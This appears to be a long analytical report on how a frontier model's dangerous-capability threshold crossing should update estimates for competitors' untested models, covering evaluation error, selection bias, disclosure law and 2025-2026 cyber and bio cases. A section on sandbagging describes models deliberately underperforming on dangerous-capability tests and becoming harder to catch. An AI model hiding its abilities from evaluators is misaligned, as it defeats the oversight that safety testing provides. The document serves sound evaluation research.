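Competitors can also learn from a breakthrough. For example, OpenAI released o1 on 17 December 2024, and five weeks later DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model only 3 ECI points behind it. A crossing that is weak evidence about competitors' current models may therefore still be a warning about their next ones. The formula above leaves out this causal effect. To include it, we would raise m(t₂) by the part of the lead we expect the competitor to have copied by t₂.

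A simpler forecast uses measured lags. If open models are usually 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, we might expect one to match an April crossing between August and November. AISI cautions against applying this forecast to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Its measured lag reflects how quickly open models matched the frontier of February and earlier, and does not predict whether they will match the jumps that followed.

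The answer may also depend on how the threshold is worded. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) compared Kimi K3 with the leading American models on a simulated 32-step network attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. By July, then, Kimi K3 had passed a threshold of one complete attack but was still some way short of a threshold of success in at least half of all attempts.

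The two institutes also asked models to write working exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web-page code. The most capable models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. A forecast of when competitors will cross the threshold therefore has to specify the test and the success rate.

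## How sure the triggering measurement is

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, it said it now believed Astra had reached that level. OpenAI tightened its safeguards after the first announcement, without waiting for the second. The two announcements are very different evidence about competitors' models, because the first depends partly on what Astra could do and partly on how much doubt OpenAI would accept before acting.

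### What OpenAI knew in August and in September

OpenAI based the August announcement on a few days of internal tests and on experts' assessments. It reached its conclusion the night before it published, while still running benchmarks. Eleven days later, OpenAI still claimed only "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

By September there was much more evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. Astra took control of the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and found and used two previously unreported flaws. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying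 computer. In the same sessions, it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

This is a demonstrated crossing, because testers watched the model do the kind of thing the threshold describes. It still involves some judgement, because the threshold requires attacks on "many" hardened critical systems and the announcement describes one browser and one operating system.

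The August announcement was a precautionary crossing, which the usual ways of testing can easily lead to. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes tests for a "bottleneck", a skill that experts think an attacker can't do without, such as laboratory technique. The developer can rule out the danger if the model can't supply the skill. If the model can, the developer can't rule out the danger, though some other obstacle may still stop the attacker. The developer may then add safeguards as a precaution, or run an uplift study in which novices simulate a core part of the attack.

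### How much a cautious rule weakens the evidence

Suppose 1,000 models each have a 15% chance of being over a threshold, so that about 150 are over it and about 850 are under it. Suppose also that developers announce a crossing for 90% of the models that are over it, or 135. They also announce crossings for some of the models that are under it, and how many depends on their rule for announcing one.

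| Rule | Chance of a false alarm | False alarms | Chance that an announced model is truly over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 20% | 170 | 135 out of 305, or 44% |
| Strict | 2% | 17 | 135 out of 152, or 89% |

In practice, a strict rule would probably also miss more true crossings. We assume that both rules catch 90% of them so that only the false alarms differ.

An outsider who hears of a crossing therefore needs to know which rule the developer used to declare it. OpenAI's August announcement doesn't state how unlikely a Critical capability must be for the company to rule it out. Someone who thought the two rules in the table equally likely would put the chance at 59%.

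### From the tested model to the untested one

Suppose a competitor's untested model also began with a 15% chance of being over the threshold. We would raise that to 40% if we knew for certain that the tested model was over, and lower it to 10.6% if we knew for certain that it was under. These are close to the 38% and 10.5% that our main example implies.

We don't know for certain, so we take an average of the two, weighted by how likely each case is:

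new chance for the untested model = (40% × chance the tested model is over) + (10.6% × chance it is under)

After an announcement under the cautious rule, this gives 0.4 × 0.44 + 0.106 × 0.56, or 24%. Under the strict rule it gives 37%. Even a perfect test would give at most 40%.

This is Jeffrey conditioning, after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Bayes' rule in its simplest form applies when we become certain of the evidence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* explains, Jeffrey thought that evidence is often too vague or ambiguous to justify certainty. His rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states for any hypothesis H and evidence E, is

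new P(H) = P(H if E) × new P(E) + P(H if not E) × new P(not E)

Here E is "the tested model is over the threshold" and H is "the untested model is over it". We could use Bayes' rule to get 44% and 89% because we had assumed rates for true and false alarms. An outsider without such rates can still read the published evidence, decide that Astra is, say, 80% likely to be over the threshold, and apply Jeffrey's rule. The encyclopedia mentions the practical objection that probably nobody has ever fully specified the direct effect of an observation on their beliefs. It is hard to judge the evidence about Astra without being influenced by what one already thinks of the whole industry.

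The rule requires the 40% and the 10.6% to be the same after the announcement as before it, a condition philosophers call rigidity. This means the announcement must bear on the untested model only through whether the tested model is over the threshold. Even then, the rule may lead people astray. Trpin (2019), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, argues that this can happen over some series of uncertain observations, even though none of them is misleading.

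### When the announcement tells us something else

The condition fails slightly in our main example. After an announcement that the tested model scored above 0, that model has a 64% chance of being over the threshold. Jeffrey's rule, with 38% and 10.5%, then gives the untested model a 28% chance of being over it, but the full calculation gave 33%. They differ because, even if the tested model is under the threshold, its high score suggests that it is only just under, which is also a reason to think the shared level is high. We can fix this by applying Jeffrey's rule to the tested model's exact capability, θ₁, instead of to whether it is over the threshold. This works because, if we knew θ₁, the test score would give no further information about other models.

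The failure is larger if the announcement reveals why the model crossed. The testers may have found a better way to get the most out of a model, such as a new set of software tools. In that case, competitors' models, including those that passed earlier tests, may also be more capable than anyone had thought, and both conditional chances should rise. If the developer instead attributes the crossing to data that only it has, the 40% is too high.

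A leaked test can make the first result a very good predictor of other models' scores while it remains a poor predictor of their danger. Suppose the 20% false-alarm rate comes entirely from the possibility that the questions and answers got onto the internet and every developer's model learned them. If that happened, every model under the threshold would also pass the test. After the first announcement, the chance that the untested model is over the threshold is still 24%, but the chance that it would trigger an announcement if its developer ran the same test is 76%, compared with 37% if false alarms were independent.

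OpenAI's new set of 20 flaws is therefore better evidence than the perfect score on the original ExploitBench. The two unreported flaws are better still, since Astra can't have learned about them from a leaked benchmark.

### Few attempts

Testing a model on long or difficult tasks is expensive, so testers may run only a few attempts. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, our best guess at its success rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, it runs from 21% to 40%.

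Even a result that sounds clear can leave a wide range of possible success rates. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of 10 attempts at the simulated network attack. The exact binomial interval for that result, which covers every success rate reasonably compatible with it, runs from 0.3% to 45%.

Suppose a threshold requires success in at least half of all attempts. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, its developer can't rule out that it meets the threshold, because the confidence interval includes 50%. The developer could rule this out if the model succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts. Shorter tests therefore lead to more precautionary crossings, even though the models are no more dangerous.

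To show how much this matters, we assume the developer in our main example announces a crossing unless it is at least 95% confident, allowing only for the test's error, that the model is under the threshold. With an error of s = 3, it announces a crossing for any score above −4.9. The table compares this with an announcement based on the score alone. All the numbers are illustrative, and both models have a 14% chance of being over the threshold beforehand.

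| When the developer announces a crossing | How often this happens | Tested model's chance | Untested model's chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score above the threshold, s = 3 | 17% | 64% | 33% |
| Can't rule it out, s = 3 | 43% | 33% | 24% |
| Can't rule it out, s = 6 | 68% | 21% | 18% |

With the poorer test, about two models in three trigger the precaution, and the announcement hardly changes our view of the competitor's model. The precaution may still be right for the developer's own model, which has a 21% chance of being dangerous.

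Repeating the same tasks reduces uncertainty only up to a point, because it doesn't show whether those tasks are a good sample of what the model might face. If a model exploited 10 of 20 flaws, the confidence interval for its success rate on flaws of that kind would run from 27% to 73%, and trying each flaw a hundred times would not narrow it much.

METR's time horizons have the same problem. In late 2025, METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take human experts 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is 11 times the bottom, or about 3.5 doublings, which is about 15 months of progress if time horizons double every 4.2 months. Part of this uncertainty comes from METR's choice of tasks, which affects the estimates for all the models it tests. We can therefore be more confident about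 which of two models has the longer time horizon than about either model's figure.

### Errors with a direction

Luck can move a score either way, but many other errors push it mostly one way:

| Source of error | Effect on the measured result |
| --- | --- |
| Leaked questions or answers | Up |
| Scoring that accepts shortcuts | Up |
| Scoring that rejects correct solutions | Down |
| A small budget of text or attempts | Down |
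| Refusals and weak elicitation | Down |
| Deliberate underperformance | Down |
| Saturation (a test that is too easy) | Down, for models at the top score |

More of these push the result down than up, so a score over the threshold is usually more trustworthy than a score under it. The same isn't always true of an announced crossing, because a developer with a cautious rule may announce one while the score is still under the threshold.

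Language models read and write in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and testers usually limit how many a model may use. A low limit stops a model before it has finished, and affects some models more than others. Astra, for example, used far fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's new exploit test, so a low limit would have exaggerated the difference between them.

The budget also determines how many times the model can try. If 10% of attempts succeed and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 65% in 10 attempts and 99.5% in 50. An attacker who can recognise a success needs only one, so a tester who reports the 10% may view the model very differently from an attacker who pays for 50 attempts.

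Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance, and refusals are the most obvious obstacle. When OpenAI tested attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Outsiders who tested only the public versions could conclude that Astra was the less capable of the two. OpenAI's published exploit results come from a less restricted version that it offers to approved security workers.

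The Frontier Model Forum recommends checking whether a low score reflects inability or refusal, using the same prompting methods for every model in a comparison, and comparing models at similar stages of development. The stage of development matters for models still in training, because a low score from an early version is not very reassuring.

### Models that hide what they can do

A model may also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) cite tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, in which frontier models did this on dangerous-capability evaluations. Bova and colleagues also argue that training against behaviour that looks dangerous may leave developers with models that are just as capable but harder to catch.

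Sandbagging does more damage to good news than to bad. We can return to the strict rule, under which 90% of models over the threshold trigger an announcement and 2% of the others do. Now suppose that half of the models that would have triggered an announcement hide their ability instead:

| Test result | Chance the model is over, if none hide | Chance if half hide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crossing announced | 89% | 80% |
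| No crossing announced | 1.8% | 9% |

A model with a clean result is now five times as likely to be dangerous as before. If the authority in charge of a halt has cleared a competitor's run because of a low score, it should check whether the testers looked for sandbagging.

### Tests that have become too easy

A test is saturated when the best models all score near the maximum, as happened with AISI's longest cyber tasks. A model's score is then only a lower bound on what it can do. In our main example, a score of exactly 2 raised the untested run's chance to 29%. If 2 were the test's maximum, the model might have scored much higher on a harder test, so we would average over every score of 2 or more, which gives 37%.

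Developers can make harder tests, but these take time to build and check. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines whether transcripts, the records of how a model worked through each task, can make up for some of the lost information. The researchers took past benchmark questions that the three best models of one half-year had all answered correctly. They then used transcripts of correct answers to these easy questions to try to predict how well the next half-year's models would do on harder ones.

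The best method had a language model compare two transcripts at a time and judge which came from the more capable model. Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the method's average squared error was 5.3 times smaller than the error from assuming each new model was as good as the average older one. The length and style of the transcripts were much less useful.

However, the method was unreliable over longer periods. In mathematics and science, it did no better than the simple assumption in four of the ten half-years tested. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. This weakness matters because a new kind of model is just the sort that might cross a threshold unexpectedly.

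The method would also be harder for outsiders to use than for developers, because companies with closed models often don't release the models' full reasoning. Hiding that reasoning made the error three to four times larger in coding, cybersecurity and science.

### A model of late detection

Bova and colleagues built a mathematical model of tests that can miss a danger but never raise a false alarm. They place all dangers on one scale, and each test looks for a particular level. A test for a level beyond what the AI system can do never detects anything. Every other test detects the danger at some rate, r, which can differ from level to level. The evaluator's estimate, ŷ, is the highest level that any test has detected.

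If the system's true level is yₜ, the chance that the estimate is no higher than some lower level y is

F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to yₜ

If the detection rate is a constant k per level, the chance that the tests detect nothing between y and the true level is e^(−k × gap), where the gap is the distance between the two. For example, with k = 0.5, the tests have a 37% chance of missing everything in the top two levels of the system's ability.

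The estimate is always too low or exactly right, so on average it is too low. With a constant rate, this bias settles at 1 ÷ k, or two levels when k is 0.5. Better tests reduce the bias but can't remove it.

Bova and colleagues work out how late evaluators will notice that systems have passed a danger threshold. On their scale of 0 to 10, the threshold is 5 and the true danger rises by one level per time step. They compare a strong set of tests with a weak one that has a quarter of the detection rate.

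| How the evaluators test | Average delay, strong tests | Average delay, weak tests | Crossing never detected, weak tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same effort at every level | 0.5 | 1.5 | just under 10% |
| Very little testing above level 6 | just under 0.5 | 1.27 | about 40% |

The average delay for the weak tests looks shorter in the second row only because it leaves out the crossings that nobody detects. With very little testing above level 6, even the strong tests miss about 10% of crossings. If the threshold is also higher than the point where testing drops off, both sets of tests miss more than 80% of crossings.

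Putting nearly all the effort into the highest levels lengthens the delay by about one time step. Until the alarm, evaluators badly underestimate how dangerous the systems are, so it comes with little warning. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current estimate and tests for more serious dangers.

They also simulate developers who cut spending on new tests as they compete to release models first. The early tests keep working at first, so the estimates seem good. Then the systems move past the levels those tests cover, and the bias grows quickly around the threshold.

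The numbers in this work are illustrative. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that detection rates are hard to infer from real evaluations and that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. The assumption of no false alarms fits a demonstrated crossing much better than a precautionary one.

If tests usually detect a danger late, an earlier model may already have crossed the threshold, and competitors would then have had longer to catch up.

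A steady bias in the tests also changes our main calculation. Suppose every test so far has understated capability by 2 points. Our best guess of −6 came from those tests, so it should be −4, and the tested model's score of 2 should be 4. The surprise is still 8, and the estimate for the untested run still rises by 3.1. But every model is 2 points more capable than we thought, so the untested run's chance of being over the threshold goes from 24% to 43%, instead of from 14% to 29%.

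## Reasoning about several tested and untested models at once

So far we have used only one result, the score of the model that crossed. By the time a developer announces a crossing, its competitors may have published results for some of their models, and some of those models will be under the threshold. These results are also evidence about the shared level, and an authority whose halt rule depends only on the crossing ignores them.

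### Tests that found no crossing

With one result from each of n developers, we replace the single score in the calculation with the average score, ȳ:

new mean = m + wₙ(ȳ − m), where wₙ = nτ² ÷ (nτ² + σ² + s²)

In the main example, the first developer's model scored 2. Suppose a second developer's model scores −4. The average is −1, which is 5 points above the −6 we expected. The weight w₂ is 32 ÷ 57 = 0.56, so our estimate for a third developer's untested run is −6 + 0.56 × 5 = −3.2. The table gives the same calculation for other scores. Its numbers, like all those from the main example, are illustrative.

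| Second developer's score | Estimate for the untested run | Chance of being over the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No second test | −2.9 | 29% |
| 2 | −1.5 | 38% |
| −1 | −2.4 | 31% |
| −4 | −3.2 | 25% |
| −8 | −4.3 | 18% |

A score under the threshold is reassuring only if it is lower than we expected. The first model's crossing raised the chance from 14% to 29%, and after it we expected the second model to score −2.9. A score of −8 therefore cancels most of that increase, while a score of −1 slightly raises the chance further.

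If the second developer's test had an error of s = 6 instead of 3, a score of −8 would lower the chance only to 23%.

### The best of several

The model that triggers a halt is often the highest scorer of several that developers have tested. It probably came top partly because its developer was ahead of the others and partly because its test score was too high. If we treat that score as if it were the only one, we will overestimate both that model's capability and the level the models share.

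*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same problem in business decisions. An executive who picks the investment with the highest estimated return will usually be disappointed, even if the estimates are right on average, because the highest estimate is likely to be too high. The blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook example in which every option has the same true value and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates is too high by 0.85 on average, and the highest of 30 by about 2.

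Picking the best-looking option can still be the right decision. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, explains that the mistake is to take the option's estimate at face value. Similarly, an authority may be right to stop the highest-scoring model first, but it shouldn't assume that the score is typical of other developers' models.

The effect is large enough to matter on public leaderboards. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks on which two of 173 models shared first place with 79.2%. The researchers repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks, ranked the models on each, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. After adjusting for the smaller samples, they estimated that the leaders' score was 0.9 percentage points too high. The benchmark's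 record rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

By their analysis, the bias shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so the same models would have a bias about five times as large on a test with only 20 tasks. But there are far fewer frontier developers than models on that leaderboard, which makes the bias smaller.

A perfect test would remove only part of the bias that comes from selecting the highest-scoring model. *Demystifying the bias from selective inference* (Lu and Deng, 2016) shows that the bias in our estimate of that model's own ability disappears as the measurement error goes to zero. But to estimate an untested run we need the level the models share, and the best of several models is likely to be well above that level however accurately we measure it. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, likewise finds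 that the best correction depends on what the decision-maker wants to know.

The fact that some model has crossed, by itself, is also weaker evidence when developers have tested more models. If they test enough, one will probably cross even when the shared level is low, so learning that one did will hardly change our estimate for the untested runs. The more models they test, the stronger the evidence if none has crossed.

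There may be more chances for a crossing than people realise, because developers test for several dangers. In December 2025, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it surveyed, most commonly for biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. If nine developers each tested one model for all three, there would be 27 chances for a model to cross a threshold.

### Using every result

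We can avoid the problem by putting every result into the calculation. Suppose three developers' models score 2, −4 and −8. The average is −3.3 and w₃ is 0.66, so we estimate that a fourth developer's untested run would score −4.2, with an 18% chance of being over the threshold. We don't need to correct further for 2 being the highest score, because the two lower scores have already pulled the average down. Which developer published first also makes no difference.

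This follows from a general argument by Dawid (1994), which *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) explains with an example from drug research. A laboratory tests ten drugs and picks the one with the best result. If the drugs are unrelated and we already know how much such drugs vary, the other nine results don't affect our estimate for the best one. But if all ten belong to the same chemical class, they have a shared level, like the models in our calculation, so nine poor results are a reason to lower our estimate for the tenth. Once we have used all ten results, knowing that this drug had the best one doesn't change our estimate.

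Leaving out the other results can cause a substantial error. In one version of Senn's example, half of the variation in the drugs' true effects comes from the class, as in our main example, but the measurements are much noisier. If a drug's measured effect is 3.25 and the laboratory chose that drug in advance, Lu and Deng's formulas give an estimate of 0.65 for its true effect. If we know instead that the drug was the best of ten, but don't know the other results, the estimate is 0.40.

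To do the same for AI models when we learn only the highest score, we need to know how likely that maximum was at each possible shared level. If developers tested n models, this likelihood is

n × f(y) × F(y)ⁿ⁻¹

Here y is the highest score, f(y) is the probability density for one model to score exactly y, and F(y) is the chance that one model scores less than y. Both f and F depend on the shared level. The last factor is the chance that all the other models scored lower. This chance is small if the shared level is high, so the factor lowers our estimate of that level, and lowers it more as n increases. If we know only that at least one model crossed a threshold of 0, the likelihood is 1 − F(0)ⁿ.

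Scores in the main example vary around the shared level with a standard deviation of 5. If the shared level is −6, the textbook figures imply that the best of three models should score about −2 and the best of 30 about 4. A top score of 2 from three models is higher than expected, so it raises our estimate for the untested runs. If the same top score came from 30 models, it would be lower than expected and should lower our estimate, even though a model has crossed the threshold.

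A different problem arises if a developer tests one model repeatedly and publishes only the attempt that crossed the threshold. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (Yekutieli, 2008) illustrates the difference with an example. Students' true abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and so do the errors in their test scores. Colleges admit only students who score above 0. If an admitted student scored 1, a professor should estimate his ability at 0.5, just as she would without the selection. But if every student could resit the test until he scored above 0, and we saw only the final score, Yekutieli's calculation for such cases gives an estimate of 0.10 for the same score, because even a weak student would eventually pass.

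*Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) describes the usual correction, dividing the likelihood by the probability that the result would be selected. For a developer's repeated tests, this is the probability that an attempt would be good enough to publish. It would be simpler for the developer to publish every attempt.

Using every result protects us only if the prior is about right. Yekutieli simulated 100,000 quantities and picked out the 932 with the most striking measurements. His 95% intervals contained the true value for 95% of those 932 with the correct prior, but for only 65% with a flat prior, which treats every possible value as equally likely. Someone who set τ far too high in our calculation would make a similar mistake and still read too much into a high score.

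### When a developer publishes nothing

We often don't have every result. Suppose a second developer has a model of about the same date as the one that scored 2 but has published nothing about its dangerous abilities. It may not have tested the model, or it may have tested it and kept the result to itself. By Bayes' rule, its silence is evidence only if the developer is more likely to stay silent after one result than after another. Three extreme cases in the main example show how much depends on this:

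| Why the developer is silent | Chance for its own model | Chance for a third developer's untested run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For reasons unrelated to the result | 29% | 29% |
| It tested the model and found no crossing | 9% | 22% |
| It tested the model, found a crossing and hid it | 72% | 42% |

An outsider has to guess how likely each explanation for a developer's silence is. If the developer has always announced crossings promptly but seldom publishes other results, its silence is mildly reassuring, and more so once the developer has had time to test. If a crossing would force the developer to stop training, it has a reason to hide one or to avoid testing. A rule that halts training when a crossing is published therefore makes silence harder to interpret.

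Disclosure laws could narrow the possibilities, but they require much less disclosure about unreleased models. California's SB 53, codified in part as *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large frontier developer deploying a new frontier model to publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. For risks from using a model internally, the developer must send a summary of any assessment to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. The California Legislature told that office to set up a confidential way to submit these summaries, so the state may know about a threshold crossing that the public doesn't.

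For a released model, an outsider can therefore expect a published summary. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith, so we can put some trust in a statement that the model didn't cross the threshold. If the summary gives no result for a particular danger, the developer may not have assessed it, or may have removed the result. The law allows redactions to protect trade secrets, public safety and national security, among other things, but the developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit.

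The absence of a published result for an unreleased model means very little. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice specifies what developers should disclose about models they use internally. They propose that developers publish benchmark scores for these models after each major update, or every 90 days if that is sooner. Developers would also disclose, in broad terms, whether an internal model is far ahead of their public ones in areas such as cyberattacks. If developers followed this schedule, a missing report would be much better evidence that something was wrong. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that news of a big shift towards internal use could push competitors to speed up, and suggest sending the most sensitive details only to regulators or trusted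 third parties.

Companies' policies can help an outsider guess whether a test has taken place. Eight of the twelve policies METR surveyed contain both capability thresholds and a commitment on when or how often to test. xAI's policy contains thresholds but, by METR's count, no such commitment, so an outsider has less reason to assume xAI has tested a given model by a given date.

### Five untested runs

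An authority usually has to consider several untested runs together. Suppose there are five comparable runs, each from a different developer, and the only result is the first developer's score of 2. Each run has a 28.5% chance of being over the threshold, so the expected number over it is 5 × 0.285, or about 1.4.

To find the chance that at least one is over, it is tempting to multiply the chances that each is under, which gives 0.715⁵ = 0.19, and subtract from 1 to get 81%. But this assumes that the runs are independent, and they all depend on the same shared level. If that level is low, probably none of them is over the threshold. If it is high, several probably are. The correct method is to work out the chance at each possible shared level, where the runs really are independent, and then average over the levels:

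| | If the runs were independent | With a shared level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected number over the threshold | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Chance that none is over | 19% | 34% |
| Chance that at least one is over | 81% | 66% |
| Chance that all five are over | 0.2% | 3% |

Before the first developer's result, the chance that at least one of the five was over the threshold was 39%. The result raised it to 66%, so the authority should think it more likely than not that another dangerous model exists, even though each run on its own is probably under the threshold.

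The shared level makes both extremes more likely. If an authority stops all five runs, there is about a one in three chance that all five models were under the threshold. If it lets them all continue, the chance that all five models are dangerous is about 16 times what it would be if the runs were independent. If two of the runs belonged to the same company, they would also share whatever that company does unusually well or badly, which would make the extremes even more likely.

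The authority can learn about all of the runs by testing one, because they are related. If the first of the five scored −8, the chance for each of the other four would fall from 29% to 18%. The authority could then decide whether to keep them stopped while it tested the next.

### Which test to run next

After a surprising crossing, testing another developer's model is more useful for judging the untested runs than retesting the same model. Retesting is still worth doing if we suspect the crossing was false, and it will help the authority decide what to do about the model that crossed.

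We attributed 3.1 points of the first model's surprise of 8 to the shared level, 3.1 to its developer's offset and 1.8 to error. More tests of that model would help us separate the error from the rest, but not the shared level from the offset, because every test measures the two added together. A second developer's model has the same shared level but its own offset. If it also scores 2, we should attribute 4.5 points of the first surprise to the shared level and 2.2 to the first developer's offset. If it scores −8, the figures become 1.7 and 4.0, and the first model's result looks more like an advance that only its developer has made.

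We can compare the options by how much uncertainty about the shared level each would leave:

| Tests so far | Variance of the shared level |
| --- | --- |
| None | 16 |
| One test of the first model | 9.8 |
| Two tests of the first model | 9.0 |
| Unlimited tests of the first model | 8.0 |
| One test each of the first model and a second developer's | 7.0 |

In this example, we learn more about untested models from a single test of a second developer's model than from any number of further tests of the first. One test of another developer's model is always at least as useful as one more equally good test of the first, and it is more useful if developers' models differ at all.

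The second developer's result matters most when the first model has crossed the threshold by a very wide margin. When we allowed for breakthroughs earlier, a margin of 20 raised our estimate for the other developers by about 1 point if the breakthrough was private and by about 24 if the shared level had jumped. We would expect a second developer's model to score about −5 in the first case and 18 in the second, so one test would nearly settle which had happened.

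If the second developer trained its model on outputs from the first developer's model, a high score may show only that the advance was easy to copy. The authority should therefore prefer a developer that works independently. It should also prefer questions that neither company has seen, since leaked questions could inflate both scores.

If the authority is worried about one particular run, it should test that run if it can. In the example, our estimate for an untested run has a standard deviation of 5.1 after the first crossing. Testing a second developer's model would reduce this to 4.8. Even if we tested enough other developers' models to know the shared level exactly, the standard deviation would still be 4, the spread between developers. One test of the run itself would reduce it to 2.6.

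## What followed when one model crossed first in 2025 and 2026

We can compare this reasoning with four cases in which one company's model reached a result first: one on biological weapons, two on simulated attacks on company networks, and one on AI research. It matters whether the models that reached the same result later already existed on the day of the first result, because a competitor that trained its model afterwards may have learned from the first.

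### Biological weapons, 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy required these for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain biological and similar weapons. According to the system card, Anthropic's published account of its tests, the company had not established that Opus 4 could do this but could no longer rule it out. In one trial, people who planned how to acquire a biological weapon with the model's help scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet.

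Two competitors followed within eleven weeks. On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI described this as a precaution in its system card, because it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. On 1 August, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. According to Google's model card, Deep Think had enough technical knowledge to reach an early-warning level, which Google sets below the threshold.

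The three companies used different thresholds, and none had shown that its model had crossed one. At least one of the later models existed in some form on 22 May. Google had announced Deep Think two days earlier and was giving it to selected testers, though it described the August version as much improved. Outsiders don't know when OpenAI finished training the model behind ChatGPT agent.

People who followed the field already expected something like the three findings that came within eleven weeks, so the findings added less evidence of a high shared level than they seem to. In February 2025, OpenAI warned in the system card for its deep research tool that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic warned the same month that its next model might well need ASL-3. A careful reader of both warnings would have found Anthropic's announcement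 in May only mildly surprising. It should have changed her estimate for OpenAI only a little, because she would already have thought an OpenAI crossing likely from the company's own warning.

One company's caution may also have encouraged others to be cautious. Once one developer has made a precautionary announcement despite the drawbacks, it is easier for the next to make one, even if their models are no more alike than before. That summer, however, Amazon tested its Nova Premier model for the same kinds of danger and judged it safe to release.

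### The first complete network attack, spring 2026

In the second case, a single tester, AISI, gave the same test to several developers' models. The test, called The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 computers. The model starts without any passwords and must complete 32 steps to take over the network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. No company's policy names this test as a threshold, so completing it is only a stand-in for a crossing. But the results are easier to compare across developers than the biology findings were.

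Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. On 30 April, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it too. AISI also gave the models separate "expert" tasks. In each task, a model must break into one system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

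| Model | Complete attacks | Average steps (of 32) | Expert tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | no figure |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 10 | no figure | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | no figure | no figure | 48.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 | 73%, later 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | about 22 | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | no figure | no figure |

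The expert scores of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are too close to rank. AISI first gave Mythos Preview 73%, which is above GPT-5.5's score, but then gave it 68.6% in its comparison of the two models, which is below. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the difference in that comparison is within the margin of error.

In April, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. In May it reported 3 of 10, without explaining the change. AISI may have tested a second version, since The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes the May chart as showing a model called GPT-5.5-Cyber. The later count is the better one to quote, but the difference means little with only ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed the attack on either count.

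### What people expected in April

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, the public evidence about competitors was mixed. Mythos Preview was in the same top group as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Codex 5.3 on AISI's easier tasks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, but it was well ahead of every other model AISI had tested on The Last Ones. AISI thought more models with these abilities were likely to appear, but did not say when.

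Anthropic expected another company to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI's result for GPT-5.5 came 23 days later.

GPT-5.5 must have been finished, or nearly finished, when Anthropic made its announcement, because three weeks is too short for a company to learn of a competitor's advance, train a frontier model that reproduces it, and have an outside body test the result. OpenAI therefore probably didn't copy Mythos Preview. On 7 April, a comparable model that could also complete the attack already existed but had not been tested.

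AISI thinks such abilities are emerging as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy, reasoning and programming, The Decoder reported. Every frontier developer is working on those improvements, so this explanation is also consistent with an advance shared across developers.

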